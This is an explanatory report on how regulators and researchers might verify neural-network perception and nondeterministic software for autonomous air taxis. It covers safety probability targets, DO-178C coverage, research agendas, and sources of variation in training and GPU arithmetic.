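# Verifying Nondeterministic and Learned Systems, and Learned Perception, for Advanced Air Mobility

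## Learned perception on aircraft and the safety standard it must meet

Advanced air mobility (AAM) covers new kinds of air transport, chiefly electric air taxis and small cargo aircraft. Its use in cities is also called urban air mobility. Developers intend many of these aircraft to fly with little or no piloting, but a pilot relies heavily on sight, especially close to the ground. An aircraft without a pilot needs software that can determine from sensor data where the landing pad is, whether anything is on it, and what other traffic is near. Engineers usually build that software as a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They set the parameters by training the network on examples instead of writing rules by hand. This is called learned perception. Showing that it is safe enough to carry passengers is hard because aviation's methods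 for checking software were developed for systems with written requirements and repeatable behaviour.

At the start of December 2026, no electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft (eVTOL) had earned type certification (design approval) from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). Three manufacturers are testing autonomous flight under an FAA pilot programme. Elroy Air's hybrid-electric cargo aircraft flew uncrewed in Louisiana. Joby and Reliable Robotics use converted Cessna Caravans with a safety pilot on board. Joby flew one across the United States, and Reliable Robotics flew one in Albuquerque under a remote pilot in California.

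### A descent to a landing pad

One task for the software is an air taxi's final approach to a vertiport, the small landing site such aircraft would use. In *Vision-Based Precision Approach and Landing for Advanced Air Mobility*, Kawamura, Kannan and colleagues simulated this approach at NASA. Their aircraft starts down a 9° slope at 500 feet and 70 knots, with the touchdown point about 3,150 feet (960 metres) ahead. An airliner on an ordinary instrument approach descends at about 3°. The United States had no vertiport design standard in force at the time, so the researchers used the FAA's heliport guidance, replacing the rotor diameter with a 36-foot wingspan. This gave a touchdown area at least 36 feet (11 metres) across.

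Their simulated camera has 4,000 by 2,000 pixels and points 9° down. The focal length they give implies that the pad appears about 60 pixels wide when the descent begins, but fewer than ten pixels high because the line of sight is so shallow. At that range, a vertical error of one pixel corresponds to more than a metre along the ground. The aircraft is moving at about 36 metres per second.

Two reasons to accept this difficulty are that satellite positioning degrades among buildings and that airport guidance beams are narrow and do not allow for different arrival angles at a vertiport (Kawamura, Dolph and colleagues, *Simulated Vision-based Approach and Landing System for Advanced Air Mobility*).

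In the design that Kawamura and colleagues describe, software finds the landing lights in the image and matches each to its known place on the ground. A geometric algorithm uses at least four of these points, all lying in one plane, to calculate the aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the pad. An extended Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against a prediction from the aircraft's motion, combines the pose with readings from inertial sensors. The system then converts the combined estimate into vertical and sideways deviations from the intended path, which guidance software would steer to reduce.

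Their simulation used no neural network and left the first step, finding and matching the lights in the image, for later work. A neural network would naturally fit there. *Vision-aided Sensing Pipeline with AI-based vertiport detection for Precision Navigation* (Miccio, Veneruso and colleagues, 2026) also uses an extended Kalman filter, combining a learned vertiport detector with inertial and other sensors. In such a design, the detector is a learning-enabled component because its behaviour comes from training, while the filter and the guidance are ordinary written software.

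Perception affects control, control moves the aircraft, and the movement changes the next image. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop. A small error may disappear over the next few images, or it may move the aircraft to a place where the images are harder to interpret and the errors grow.

### The perception functions

Researchers have studied locating the landing site more than any other function. For runways, *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on datasets for autonomous landing, describes deep-learning pipelines that run from detecting the runway through pose estimation to guidance. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026) notes that an aircraft landing vertically needs a precise fix on a site directly beneath it. *Development and Testing for Perception Based Autonomous Landing of a Long-Range QuadPlane* (2025) adds that processing delay and pose error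 matter much more during a vertical descent. A pad 11 metres across leaves almost no room for error in any direction, while a runway leaves hundreds of metres along its length.

A system that detects other aircraft estimates the direction of each aircraft in view and, if possible, its distance and closing speed. Avoidance logic uses these estimates to choose a turn, a climb or a descent. The targets are small and mostly far away, and good training video is scarce. Aerospace Testing International reported that NASA built a camera pod to collect such video and flew it on a piloted helicopter in Florida.

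The aircraft must detect whether a person, a vehicle or a piece of equipment is blocking the landing pad. The output is close to a yes or no, and the aircraft then continues, breaks off the approach or diverts. A missed obstacle can lead to a collision, while a false alarm makes a battery-powered aircraft go around, using energy it may need later.

A network can also keep the aircraft on the taxiway before take-off or after landing. It uses an image of the centreline to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the line and the angle between the line and the aircraft's nose. The steering then drives both towards zero.

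These outputs need different requirements. A requirement for a distance or an angle can limit the size of the error, while one for detecting an obstacle should limit the rates of misses and false alarms.

### Training a network and freezing it

Most of these networks are trained by supervised learning. Engineers collect images and label each with the right answer, such as the pixel positions of the pad's four corners. They choose the network's structure and a few settings, called hyperparameters, that govern training. The network's parameters start at initial values, often random. The training program then runs images through the network, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times.

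Written out, training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small:

(1/n) × Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here f is the network, xᵢ is one of the n training images, yᵢ is its correct answer, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from that answer. The formula covers only the training images, but the aircraft needs good answers on images that nobody collected. The network's ability to give them is called generalisation, and engineers estimate it by testing the network on labelled images held back from training. Goodloe writes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that in machine learning "the data is the algorithm". The code that runs the network is short and much the same for a pad detector as for a bird classifier, but the parameters differ because they are learned from the data.

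Engineers can freeze the network before the aircraft enters service, so that its parameters no longer change. An authority certifies a particular design, and a network that kept learning would drift from the one the authority examined. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring the safety of applications that keep improving in service "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Freezing the network prevents drift, but it doesn't solve the problem that nobody wrote down the network's behaviour.

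### How bad a failure is, and how rare it must be

Engineers begin aviation safety work by listing the aircraft's functions, asking how each could fail, and judging the effect on the aircraft and the people in it. How something fails can matter more than which part failed. If the air taxi loses its position estimate at 200 feet and the system reports the loss, the aircraft can climb away and try again. If the estimate instead shifts ten metres sideways without warning, the aircraft may descend accurately to the wrong place.

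Each failure condition is then assigned a severity class, and the worse the class, the rarer the failure must be. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* sets out this relationship for large transport aeroplanes. The usual scale, with the design assurance level for each class, is as follows.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some extra crew work | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | D |
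| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

A probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour means one event, on average, in a billion hours of flying. The number looks arbitrary, but it comes from a short calculation, which ANAC's *Safety Objectives for Powered-Lift Certification Level 2* (2025) lays out. (ANAC is Brazil's civil aviation authority.) Start from a tolerable rate of serious accidents for large aeroplanes, one in a million flight hours. Assume that failures of aircraft systems account for a tenth of them. Assume also that a large aeroplane has about a hundred separate ways to fail catastrophically, and share the allowance out equally:

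10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

For the simplest small aeroplanes, the same reasoning starts from a higher accident rate (10⁻⁴) and only ten catastrophic failure conditions, and gives a limit of 10⁻⁶.

Winged air taxis fall between these cases. US rules class them as powered-lift, meaning aircraft that take off and land vertically on engine-driven lift and use fixed wings in cruise. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) places VTOL aircraft that carry passengers commercially, or fly over congested areas, in an "enhanced" category and holds them to the airliner figure. ANAC lists the European requirement for flight over congested areas as 10⁻⁹ or less for each catastrophic failure condition, with assurance level A. The FAA's 2024 draft policy proposed less than 10⁻⁸ and level B for aircraft carrying passengers for hire. ANAC separately calculated the same 10⁻⁸ from a fatal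 accident rate of about 10⁻⁵, again attributing a tenth of accidents to system failures and dividing that share among a hundred failure conditions.

The tenfold gap follows older differences in helicopter regulation. European rules mostly limit commercial flights over hostile, built-up areas to multi-engine helicopters certified to a high standard, while Brazil and the United States have long accepted single-engine helicopters over their cities.

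The FAA has since issued its final policy, more than two years after the draft. The Air Current, a trade publication, reports that the policy drops the distinction between private flights and flights for hire. It sets four certification levels by passenger seats and gross weight alone, with stricter objectives for larger and heavier aircraft. The draft's 10⁻⁸ is therefore no longer a reliable guide to what the FAA requires of a given air taxi. The FAA's *Type Certification—Powered-lift*, the criteria it published in July 2025 for battery-powered designs of up to six passenger seats and 12,500 pounds, often states the required probability in words rather than as a number. For example, an aircraft certified for instrument flight must be capable of continued safe flight and landing after any stability-augmentation failure not shown to be "extremely improbable".

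The calculation assigns a tenth of the allowance to systems because human error, weather and operational problems have historically caused most accidents. That assumption is doubtful for an aircraft without a pilot. Once software takes over the pilot's visual tasks, some of what used to count as human error becomes system failure. Both the systems' share of the allowance and the number of ways they could fail catastrophically would grow, so nobody can tell from the old figures what dividing the first by the second would give.

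Detector accuracy is also measured per image, whereas the safety standard is a probability of failure per flight hour. A detector that is right on 99.9% of images, at 30 images a second, is wrong about twice a minute. The filter absorbs many isolated errors and many others are harmless, so this does not amount to a hundred catastrophic failures an hour. But accuracy per image is weak evidence of the probability of failure per flight hour until someone has worked out how the errors affect the aircraft.

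### How aviation assures ordinary software

Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, describes how the industry has treated physical components and software separately. Physical components wear out and fail at random over time, so probability targets suit them, and engineers measure their failure rates and add them up. Software fails because of a mistake in its design, and the failure returns whenever the same inputs and internal state return. Engineers therefore control the process that produces the software, and the design assurance level sets how strict that process must be. DO-178C is the governing guideline for software on civil aircraft.

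The process begins with requirements, which engineers refine in stages into code. Goodloe, a NASA researcher, says a requirement should ideally state that if condition ψ holds when the program starts, the program must end in a state where condition φ holds. A requirement this precise is an actionable specification because it defines wrong behaviour and engineers can test it, prove it or monitor it in flight. At each stage, engineers must show traceability, meaning that every requirement can be traced to the code that implements it and every piece of code can be traced back to a requirement. Coding rules forbid constructions whose behaviour is hard to predict, such as recursion and dynamic memory allocation.

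Engineers derive tests from the requirements, then measure coverage to see how thoroughly those tests exercised the code. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or leftover code that should be removed. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means that each condition inside a decision takes both values and is shown to change the outcome on its own.

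The difference is easy to see in a decision with two conditions, such as letting the air taxi continue its descent only if the pad is in sight AND the pad is clear.

| Test | Pad in sight | Pad clear | Continue descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | No |
| 3 | True | False | No |

Only "in sight" changes between tests 1 and 2, and the outcome changes with it. Likewise, only "clear" and the outcome change between tests 1 and 3. These three tests satisfy MC/DC, so the case with both conditions false is unnecessary. If a programmer typed OR instead of AND, the faulty program could still meet the Level B requirement by passing two tests, one with both conditions true and one with both false. Test 2 would expose the mistake. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can require as few as eleven tests.

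These checks assume that the code contains decisions and that requirements justify them. A pad detector's code has few decisions, and none of its individual parameters traces to a requirement, so the checks provide little information about the network.

### Verification, validation, certification and autonomy

Suppose a requirement states that the position estimate must be accurate to two metres when the aircraft is within 100 metres of the pad in daylight. Verification checks whether the software meets this requirement. Validation checks whether the requirement is the right one, including whether two metres is tight enough for this pad in a gusting wind and whether covering only daylight is enough for an aircraft that will fly on winter evenings. A network can pass verification and still be unsafe if the requirement is wrong.

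The FAA criteria for engine control set separate requirements for software verification and system performance. The software must have a verification method that the agency accepts and whose rigour matches the hazard. The applicant must also show by test or analysis that the control system performs its intended functions throughout the approved flight envelope.

Certification is the authority's formal finding that an aircraft's design meets the rules that apply to it. Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to the FAA, explains that a machine-learning component cannot be shown to be safe by itself, because safety is not an intrinsic property of the component. The same component may be safe in one system and unsafe in another. A landing-pad detector that only draws a box on a pilot's display has a far easier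 standard to meet than the same detector steering an aircraft to the ground with no pilot on board.

Those two cases also illustrate the difference between machine learning and autonomy, which news reports often conflate. Aerospace America describes an autonomous system as one with delegated authority to choose and act towards a goal within set bounds. Machine learning is one way of building a function. The detector behind the pilot's display was built that way, but it has no authority to act. A system that picks an emergency landing site and flies there is autonomous even if it uses only hand-written rules. The flights under the FAA's pilot programme are tests of autonomy, but readers cannot infer from that how much of the onboard perception was learned.

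### The order of the work

For an aircraft that depends on learned perception, Neogi asks for checks on the component, on the assumptions about its surroundings, and on whether the two together provide the safety the aircraft needs. The work starts with requirements and data, because every later check needs something to check against, and with a statement of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the function must work. The difficulty Goodloe describes arises at this stage, because engineers can specify an accuracy of two metres, but nobody knows how to define exactly what a landing pad looks like in an image.

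Testing on images and in flight comes next. Neogi calls it indispensable but insufficient, because it is unclear what coverage would mean for a learned component. Mathematical proof can show whether a property holds for every input in a stated range, rather than for the single input a test checks, but the methods struggle with large networks. Testing and proof both concern the network alone, so engineers then analyse the closed loop to determine whether the remaining errors can take the aircraft outside safe limits. If that analysis leaves doubt, a runtime monitor can check the network's outputs during flight and hand control to a simpler system. Finally, the applicant assembles the evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that the aircraft is safe for its stated use, and submits it to the certification authority.

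## Why research agendas make this a condition of autonomous air mobility

Since 2014, several US research bodies have argued that autonomous aircraft cannot enter wide service until engineers can verify learned or hard-to-predict software. They argue that a large air-taxi service needs fewer pilots than aircraft to keep costs down, but removing the pilot also removes the person who looks out of the window and steps in when the automation fails. Trained models are the strongest candidates to take over the pilot's visual lookout, but there is no accepted method yet for showing that such a model is safe enough. Some parts of this argument have much stronger support than others.

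### What the agendas ask for

The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), the first of these agendas, identifies eight high-priority research projects, four of which its committee judged the most urgent and difficult. One of the four was to "characterize and bound the behavior of adaptive/nondeterministic systems" over their whole lives. The other three covered operation without continuous human oversight, modelling and simulation, and standards for verification, validation and certification. The committee held that advanced autonomous systems could not enter the national airspace without results from all eight projects.

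The committee's main reason was that testing cannot keep up with system complexity. Engineers usually test avionics with a large set of scripts covering the expected inputs and configurations, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with complexity. Twenty on/off settings give about a million combinations, and thirty give about a billion. The committee concluded that faster processors and cloud computing would not solve this problem, and asked for methods that go beyond comparing inputs with outputs. It also wanted better mathematical models, because design tools commonly assume linear behaviour and normally distributed errors.

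The committee was thinking of wind gusts, drifting sensors and software that improves with experience. Only part of this reasoning applies to a frozen network, but the problem of too many inputs applies in full because a camera image has millions of pixels.

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) reports on three workshops for the Computing Community Consortium, which brings together US computing researchers. Its section on urban air mobility lists several gaps, including verification techniques for "non-determinism, complexity, and uncertainty", safety arguments based on evidence, analysis that works at scale, and standard requirements. Elsewhere, the authors call the lack of actionable requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. They also warn that their choice of use cases leans heavily towards the interests of some participants.

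NASA and Boeing then organised a roadmap called Vision 2045 with Collins Aerospace, GE and three universities. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, says the roadmap was published in January 2023 and sorts research needs into short, medium and long term. Boeing and NASA's *2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop* (2022) gives the project's starting questions, including whether current testing is sufficient for systems that use machine learning and where DO-178C fails to meet the needs of those systems. The team also asked how to account for what people do for safety today that no written requirement covers. UT Austin's Center for Autonomy, in *Autonomy Verification & Validation Roadmap and Vision 2045*, ties the work directly to advanced air mobility.

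The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) approved the most recent agenda, *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), in which its task force named safety assurance and workforce training as the two most critical gaps. The task force wrote that a neural network controller may act randomly while it trains, but the finished design will probably give the same response whenever the state is the same. The difficulty it raised, instead of nondeterminism, is that a slightly different state could produce a drastically different response. Failure probabilities describe such behaviour poorly.

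The agendas also disagree about how much has to change. Topcu and colleagues call for a major rethink of assurance and warn against merely adapting existing practice. Morris and Brat (2025) describe a NASA approach that carefully modifies the industry's standards for developing aircraft systems and assessing their safety. The AIAA task force wants to shift from trying to prove safety to managing risk, and to judge each verification activity by how much assurance it gives for its cost.

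These documents are not independent of one another. Ufuk Topcu chaired the 2020 workshops and led one university's part in Vision 2045. Kerianne Hobbs advised the Vision 2045 team and later led the AIAA task force. Many contributors also work on verification, and research agendas help direct money to the fields they describe. The documents' agreement shows what specialists in this field believe, but the argument needs support from other sources.

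### Fewer pilots than aircraft

Topcu and colleagues write that operating at scale is "financially feasible only with increasing autonomy" in both the aircraft and the airspace. Boeing and NASA likewise expect new services to start with humans in control and then become more autonomous to stay economically viable. Neither source gives figures, but simple arithmetic shows why both might be right.

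Putting a pilot in every air taxi is expensive because each aircraft carries so few passengers. A five-seat air taxi has one pilot for four passengers, while an airliner with two pilots and 180 passengers has one for every 90. If the air taxi pilot instead supervised four aircraft from the ground, and a passenger took the pilot's seat in each, one operator would serve 20 passengers. Matching the airliner would take 18 aircraft per operator. This comparison is rough, because air taxi trips are short and one aircraft can carry several loads in the time an airliner carries one.

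Engineers write the general case as m:N, where m operators control N aircraft. *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, by a government and industry working group, says that aircraft may eventually become autonomous enough for one person or a small team to operate many at once. In NASA research reported by Aerospace America, however, operators could focus on only one problem at a time, and a consultant who heard the presentation understood the researchers to say that more than four aircraft would be problematic. If that limit holds, one operator could not supervise eighteen aircraft unless they very rarely needed help. The finding therefore weakens the business case for remote supervision and raises the demands on the software.

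Scale also makes the safety target harder to live with. Georgia Tech's *Safe Aviation Autonomy with Learning-Enabled Components in the Loop* expects future autonomous aviation to complete millions of flights a day. Take just one million flights of fifteen minutes each, which is 250,000 flight hours. If each aircraft has a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the expected number of catastrophic failures is:

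250,000 × 100 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.025 per day

That is about one every forty days. At 10⁻⁸, the limit in the FAA's superseded draft, it would be one every four days. A fleet of that size might need stricter limits than today's, and the public might demand them.

The same economics limit what companies can spend on verification. NASA researcher Gregory (2025) lists thin profit margins among the difficulties of urban air autonomy because they rule out long, expensive development programmes.

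### The eye and the safeguard

A remote pilot flying one aircraft over a reliable video link can still watch the landing pad. When one pilot is responsible for several aircraft, a problem with one leaves nobody watching the others. This arrangement needs machine perception, and it is also how companies start to save money on pilots.

The pilot is also a safeguard. The National Research Council committee pointed out that people monitor automated systems, limit what the systems do and help them through situations nobody foresaw. It gave the example of an autopilot that disengages when something fails and leaves the pilot with a sudden and perhaps unreasonable workload. With no pilot on board, the system would have to recognise the failure, choose a response and recover by itself.

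The committee considered lighter forms of supervision, in which an operator might regain full awareness and control every fifteen minutes, or only when the system raised an alert. Either could work in cruise, but a landing leaves little time. The approach that Kawamura and colleagues simulated begins less than a kilometre from the pad. The aircraft would cover that distance in under half a minute at its starting speed, or somewhat longer as it slows down. An operator who had been attending to another aircraft would have to understand the scene and act in that time.

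Pilots also give the industry a way to learn from accidents. According to the AIAA task force, the industry responds to accidents by improving training or by adding requirements to the system's design and testing. Without a pilot, better training can fix much less, so more of each lesson has to become a requirement that engineers can verify.

### Whether the replacement has to be learned

Machine learning is attractive where people can recognise something but cannot write down how. According to Aerospace America, learned models can perform functions for which explicit rules are impractical, but conventional assurance handles these models less well. A tool cart, a folded wheelchair or a child can block a pad, and no short list of rules covers what they all look like from above in the rain. Cofer calls perception a strong point for machine learning but also the hardest function to verify, because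 the networks are large and the requirements are hard to state.

Still, autonomy does not require learning. On an expert panel reported by Aerospace America, Neogi noted that the space industry already runs autonomous systems without AI. But perception is much simpler in orbit than around an air taxi. Gregory describes the air taxi's surroundings as changing, unstructured and three-dimensional, and lists perception in all weather among the unsolved challenges.

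Other equipment can replace learned vision more fully for some functions than for others. Satellite navigation works well for finding position in the open, and ground transmitters could support it near a vertiport. Andy Lacher, interviewed by Uncrewed Systems Technology (2024), said that engineers can build multi-aircraft systems without AI. He suggested only that AI-enabled machine vision "might be required" for an aircraft to land properly on a runway, perhaps as an addition to precision navigation.

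Many aircraft broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B. The National Research Council committee expected that safely avoiding other aircraft without human supervision would depend on redundancy, such as combining ADS-B with radar. It also required such a system to cope with aircraft that do not broadcast. Radar can detect some of these without a trained network, but a small aircraft has limited room and power for radar.

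A vertiport could use fixed sensors or staff to check that its pad is clear, but an aircraft forced to land elsewhere would have no such help. One session of the Boeing and NASA workshop covered choosing emergency landing sites from maps. This is useful over a crowded city, but maps cannot show whether people are standing on the chosen site when the aircraft has to land.

A pilotless service between a few well-equipped vertiports might need little or no learned vision. The case for it is much stronger when the aircraft must land in unprepared places or notice things that nobody listed in advance. Most ambitious plans for air mobility eventually require at least one of these capabilities, if only for emergencies.

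### What developers cannot yet show

In 2023 Cofer identified two places where aviation could start using machine learning. Engineers could use a complex network, tested as a black box, where failure has only minor effects. They could use a simple network even at the highest assurance level if it has a few well-defined numerical inputs with known ranges. Cofer excluded images from this second group and wrote that complex networks could not yet satisfy its objectives. A network that lands an aircraft by camera fits neither case because it is complex and its failure can kill people.

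A year later, NASA researchers set out the evidence a certification authority might want. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) largely covered the easier case of networks trained by supervised learning and then frozen. It listed evidence ranging from the requirements and the data to the network's behaviour once installed in the aircraft, but left open how much would be sufficient for a function of a given criticality. That September, Agogino and colleagues published a broader memorandum, *Challenges and proposed solutions to development and assurance of autonomy in aviation* (2024).

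The AIAA task force suggests pairing a complex autonomous system with a simpler safety mechanism that overrides it when necessary, so that only the simpler mechanism may need to be proven safe. This is the most serious challenge to the claim that the network itself must be verified, but it is easier to apply to control than to perception. A mechanism that limits bank angle can measure the bank angle, whereas one that checks for an obstacle on the pad needs its own reliable way of detecting the obstacle. The task force itself lists assurance of learned perception as a gap and asks for better architectures to address it.

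### Pilotless programmes in late 2026

Joby and Archer, the companies closest to carrying paying passengers, both plan to start with a pilot on board, so their first passenger flights do not require verified learned perception. AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reports that those flights have slipped to 2027 and depend on flight-test milestones.

Wisk is the exception, because it has applied to the FAA for type certification of an aircraft designed to carry passengers autonomously from the start. On its first flight, the Generation 6 aircraft took off vertically, hovered and performed stabilised manoeuvres at the company's test site in Hollister, California, according to Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026). In November Wisk opened a vertiport there, where it will test navigation in low visibility and landings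 without GPS, as AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) reports. The tests show that Wisk takes the loss of satellite navigation seriously. Landing without GPS requires another source of position, and a camera is an obvious candidate, but radar or a radio beacon could also provide it, so the tests do not show that Wisk relies on a neural network.

The converted Caravans of Joby and Reliable Robotics are further along in flight testing but still carry safety pilots. *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance* (Brat, 2025) lists both companies and Wisk among the industrial collaborators in NASA's assurance research, though Joby's link comes through the former company Xwing. Their collaboration suggests that they see a need for assurance tools, but it doesn't establish what systems their aircraft use.

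US policy follows a similar order. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Advanced Air Mobility National Strategy* (2025) includes new automation capabilities in what the country should demonstrate. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DOT's AAM National Strategy Sets 10-Year Policy Course for Air Taxis and Autonomy* reports that Congress required the strategy and that more than 100 experts from over 25 federal agencies contributed to it. Automation is one of the strategy's six pillars, and Daleo's *'We're Going to Get the Flying Cars'* lists faster research on autonomy among the strategy's priorities. Autonomy Global's *The 2025 AAM National Strategy & Comprehensive Plan* gives the milestones as demonstrations in 2027, operations in several cities by 2030 and highly autonomous services in 2035.

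On that timetable, verification is a condition of the services planned for 2035, and earlier piloted flights could help to meet it. The AIAA task force notes that new technology has traditionally entered aviation through uses where the risk is under control, then moved to more critical ones as experience accumulated. A detector could run on a piloted air taxi without controlling the aircraft while engineers compared its output with what was actually on the pad. This would produce evidence from real operations, but only from the routes the piloted service flies and the weather it flies in.

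### NASA's research programmes

NASA has been the main institution turning these agendas into research. The National Academies published a list of NASA's research challenges that adopted the 2014 committee's language and included finding ways to keep "adaptive/non-deterministic collaborative systems" trustworthy in real time. NASA's System-Wide Safety project later ran a programme on assuring complex autonomous systems, which held its closeout meeting in April 2025. Brat reports that NASA's Ames centre created or updated more than ten tools under the programme, covering every stage of development from writing requirements to monitoring in flight. Many of the tools are open source, and he lists Boeing, GE and the FAA among the users or interested parties.

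NASA also funds university research through its University Leadership Initiative. The University of Illinois led a programme on safe urban air mobility from 2023 to 2026 (AVIATE, *NASA ULI (University Leadership Initiative)*). The researchers expected future aircraft to mix learned modules with hand-written ones, and set out to build verification tools that could handle both. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University leads a four-year, $6.7 million project on aircraft systems that learn independently and still make safe decisions, according to Georgia Tech (2025), one of its partners. Such systems are harder to verify than a frozen network, and closer to what the 2014 committee had in mind.

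In August 2026 NASA awarded about $30 million to four more university projects. AVweb's *NASA Funds AI Avionics Research* reports that one of them, led by Somil Bansal at Stanford, will spend four years developing avionics that use machine learning and continuously reinforce safety in operation. The other three concern supersonic propulsion, aircraft noise and designing aircraft with certification in mind. If the Embry-Riddle and Stanford projects keep to schedule, they will end in about 2029 and 2030. That leaves developers and regulators roughly five years to turn the results into accepted practice before the strategy's date for highly autonomous services.

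## What makes a learned system nondeterministic, and why the usual checks fail

A system is nondeterministic if it can behave differently given the same inputs and starting state. A frozen network is normally deterministic because it applies the same arithmetic with the same parameters every time. The expert panel that Aerospace America covered therefore listed "All AI is non-deterministic" as a myth. EUROCAE's *WG 114* page, however, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. EUROCAE writes European standards for aviation equipment, and this working group is drafting the one for machine learning, ED-324, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

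The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates learned AI, which stays static in operation, from learning AI, which keeps changing. It calls learned AI "fixed and deterministic", a point the agency's chief AI adviser repeated to an advisory committee (Pham, 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). But the roadmap also asks for testing tools suited to the "stochastic nature of AI". *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) pairs "nondeterministic" with "highly adaptive", giving the word a meaning closer to "hard to predict".

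Much of this disagreement arises because people are looking at different parts of the system. Training is random, parallel arithmetic can be nondeterministic, and a camera never delivers exactly the same image twice. Engineers can remove, bound or model each of these sources of variation. Hard-to-predict behaviour is a separate problem that needs different remedies. For example, fixing a random seed controls randomness in training but does not define what a runway looks like.

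### Random training runs

Training starts from random parameters and shuffles the images, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. Nearly all of that spread came from the limited size of the test set. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation between runs would be only 0.033 percentage points on unlimited fresh images of the same kind.

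The networks were almost equal in quality, but they made different mistakes. For example, only about 36% of them classified one test image correctly. Jordan cites earlier work showing that two independently trained networks disagree with each other about as often as each one errs. At this error rate, they would disagree on roughly 560 of the 10,000 test images.

Evidence about one network therefore doesn't transfer to its retrained successor, even if the two have the same score. Their accuracy can differ more on unfamiliar data. When Jordan trained 1,000 larger networks on photographs, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Two pad detectors could score about the same on a standard test set and differ noticeably in conditions it doesn't contain.

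Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, look for the sources of variation by changing one source of randomness at a time, holding the others fixed, and counting how often the resulting networks disagree. Fixing every seed may not make training repeatable. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports different trained networks from identical starting values and identical batches of images, because the graphics processor (GPU) added its own randomness. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), settings that force repeatable results on one type of GPU don't carry over to another.

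Engineers only have to preserve the result of training, not reproduce it, because each trained model is itself a deterministic function, as *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) points out. They can freeze the parameters, record a digital fingerprint of the file, and verify only that network. But the FAA expects every updated version to go through safety assurance, so retraining to fix one bad approach means checking all the others again.

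### Arithmetic on parallel processors

Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A neural network consists largely of long sums, and a parallel processor splits each sum among many units that may finish in a different order each time.

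In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) ran the same floating-point sum ten times and got five different answers, which differed only in the sixteenth and seventeenth digits. When they fixed the order of addition, all ten answers agreed. Many routines give the same result on every run on a single device, but *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees two GPU designs will use the same routine. A network tested in the laboratory may therefore give slightly different numbers on the aircraft's computer.

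*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) describes a test that kept the network, images and processor the same and changed only the software library that does the arithmetic. The outputs differed on all 1,000 images, agreeing on average in about 15 of the 23 binary digits that store a number's precision, but no predicted label changed. Labels can change near a decision boundary, though, and the paper cites earlier experiments in which specially constructed images received different labels on different processors. Comparing outputs bit by bit will detect the problem, provided the engineers know which library ran. In one of the paper's trials, the software accepted a request for one library and silently used another.

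Integer arithmetic removes this variation because adding integers is exact as long as no total overflows, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra converted their networks to 8-bit integers, every output was identical across the ARM processors they tested. The result does not extend to all x86 (Intel-type) chips, because one common x86 instruction caps intermediate totals that grow too large.

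Converting to integers also changes the network's answers, so the converted network is the one that needs verifying. Engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA took the other route and bounded the difference (Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*). They distinguish four levels at which a copy can match the trained model:

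- the mathematical formula
- the number formats
- the exact order of operations
- the assignment of those operations to hardware, at which every bit agrees

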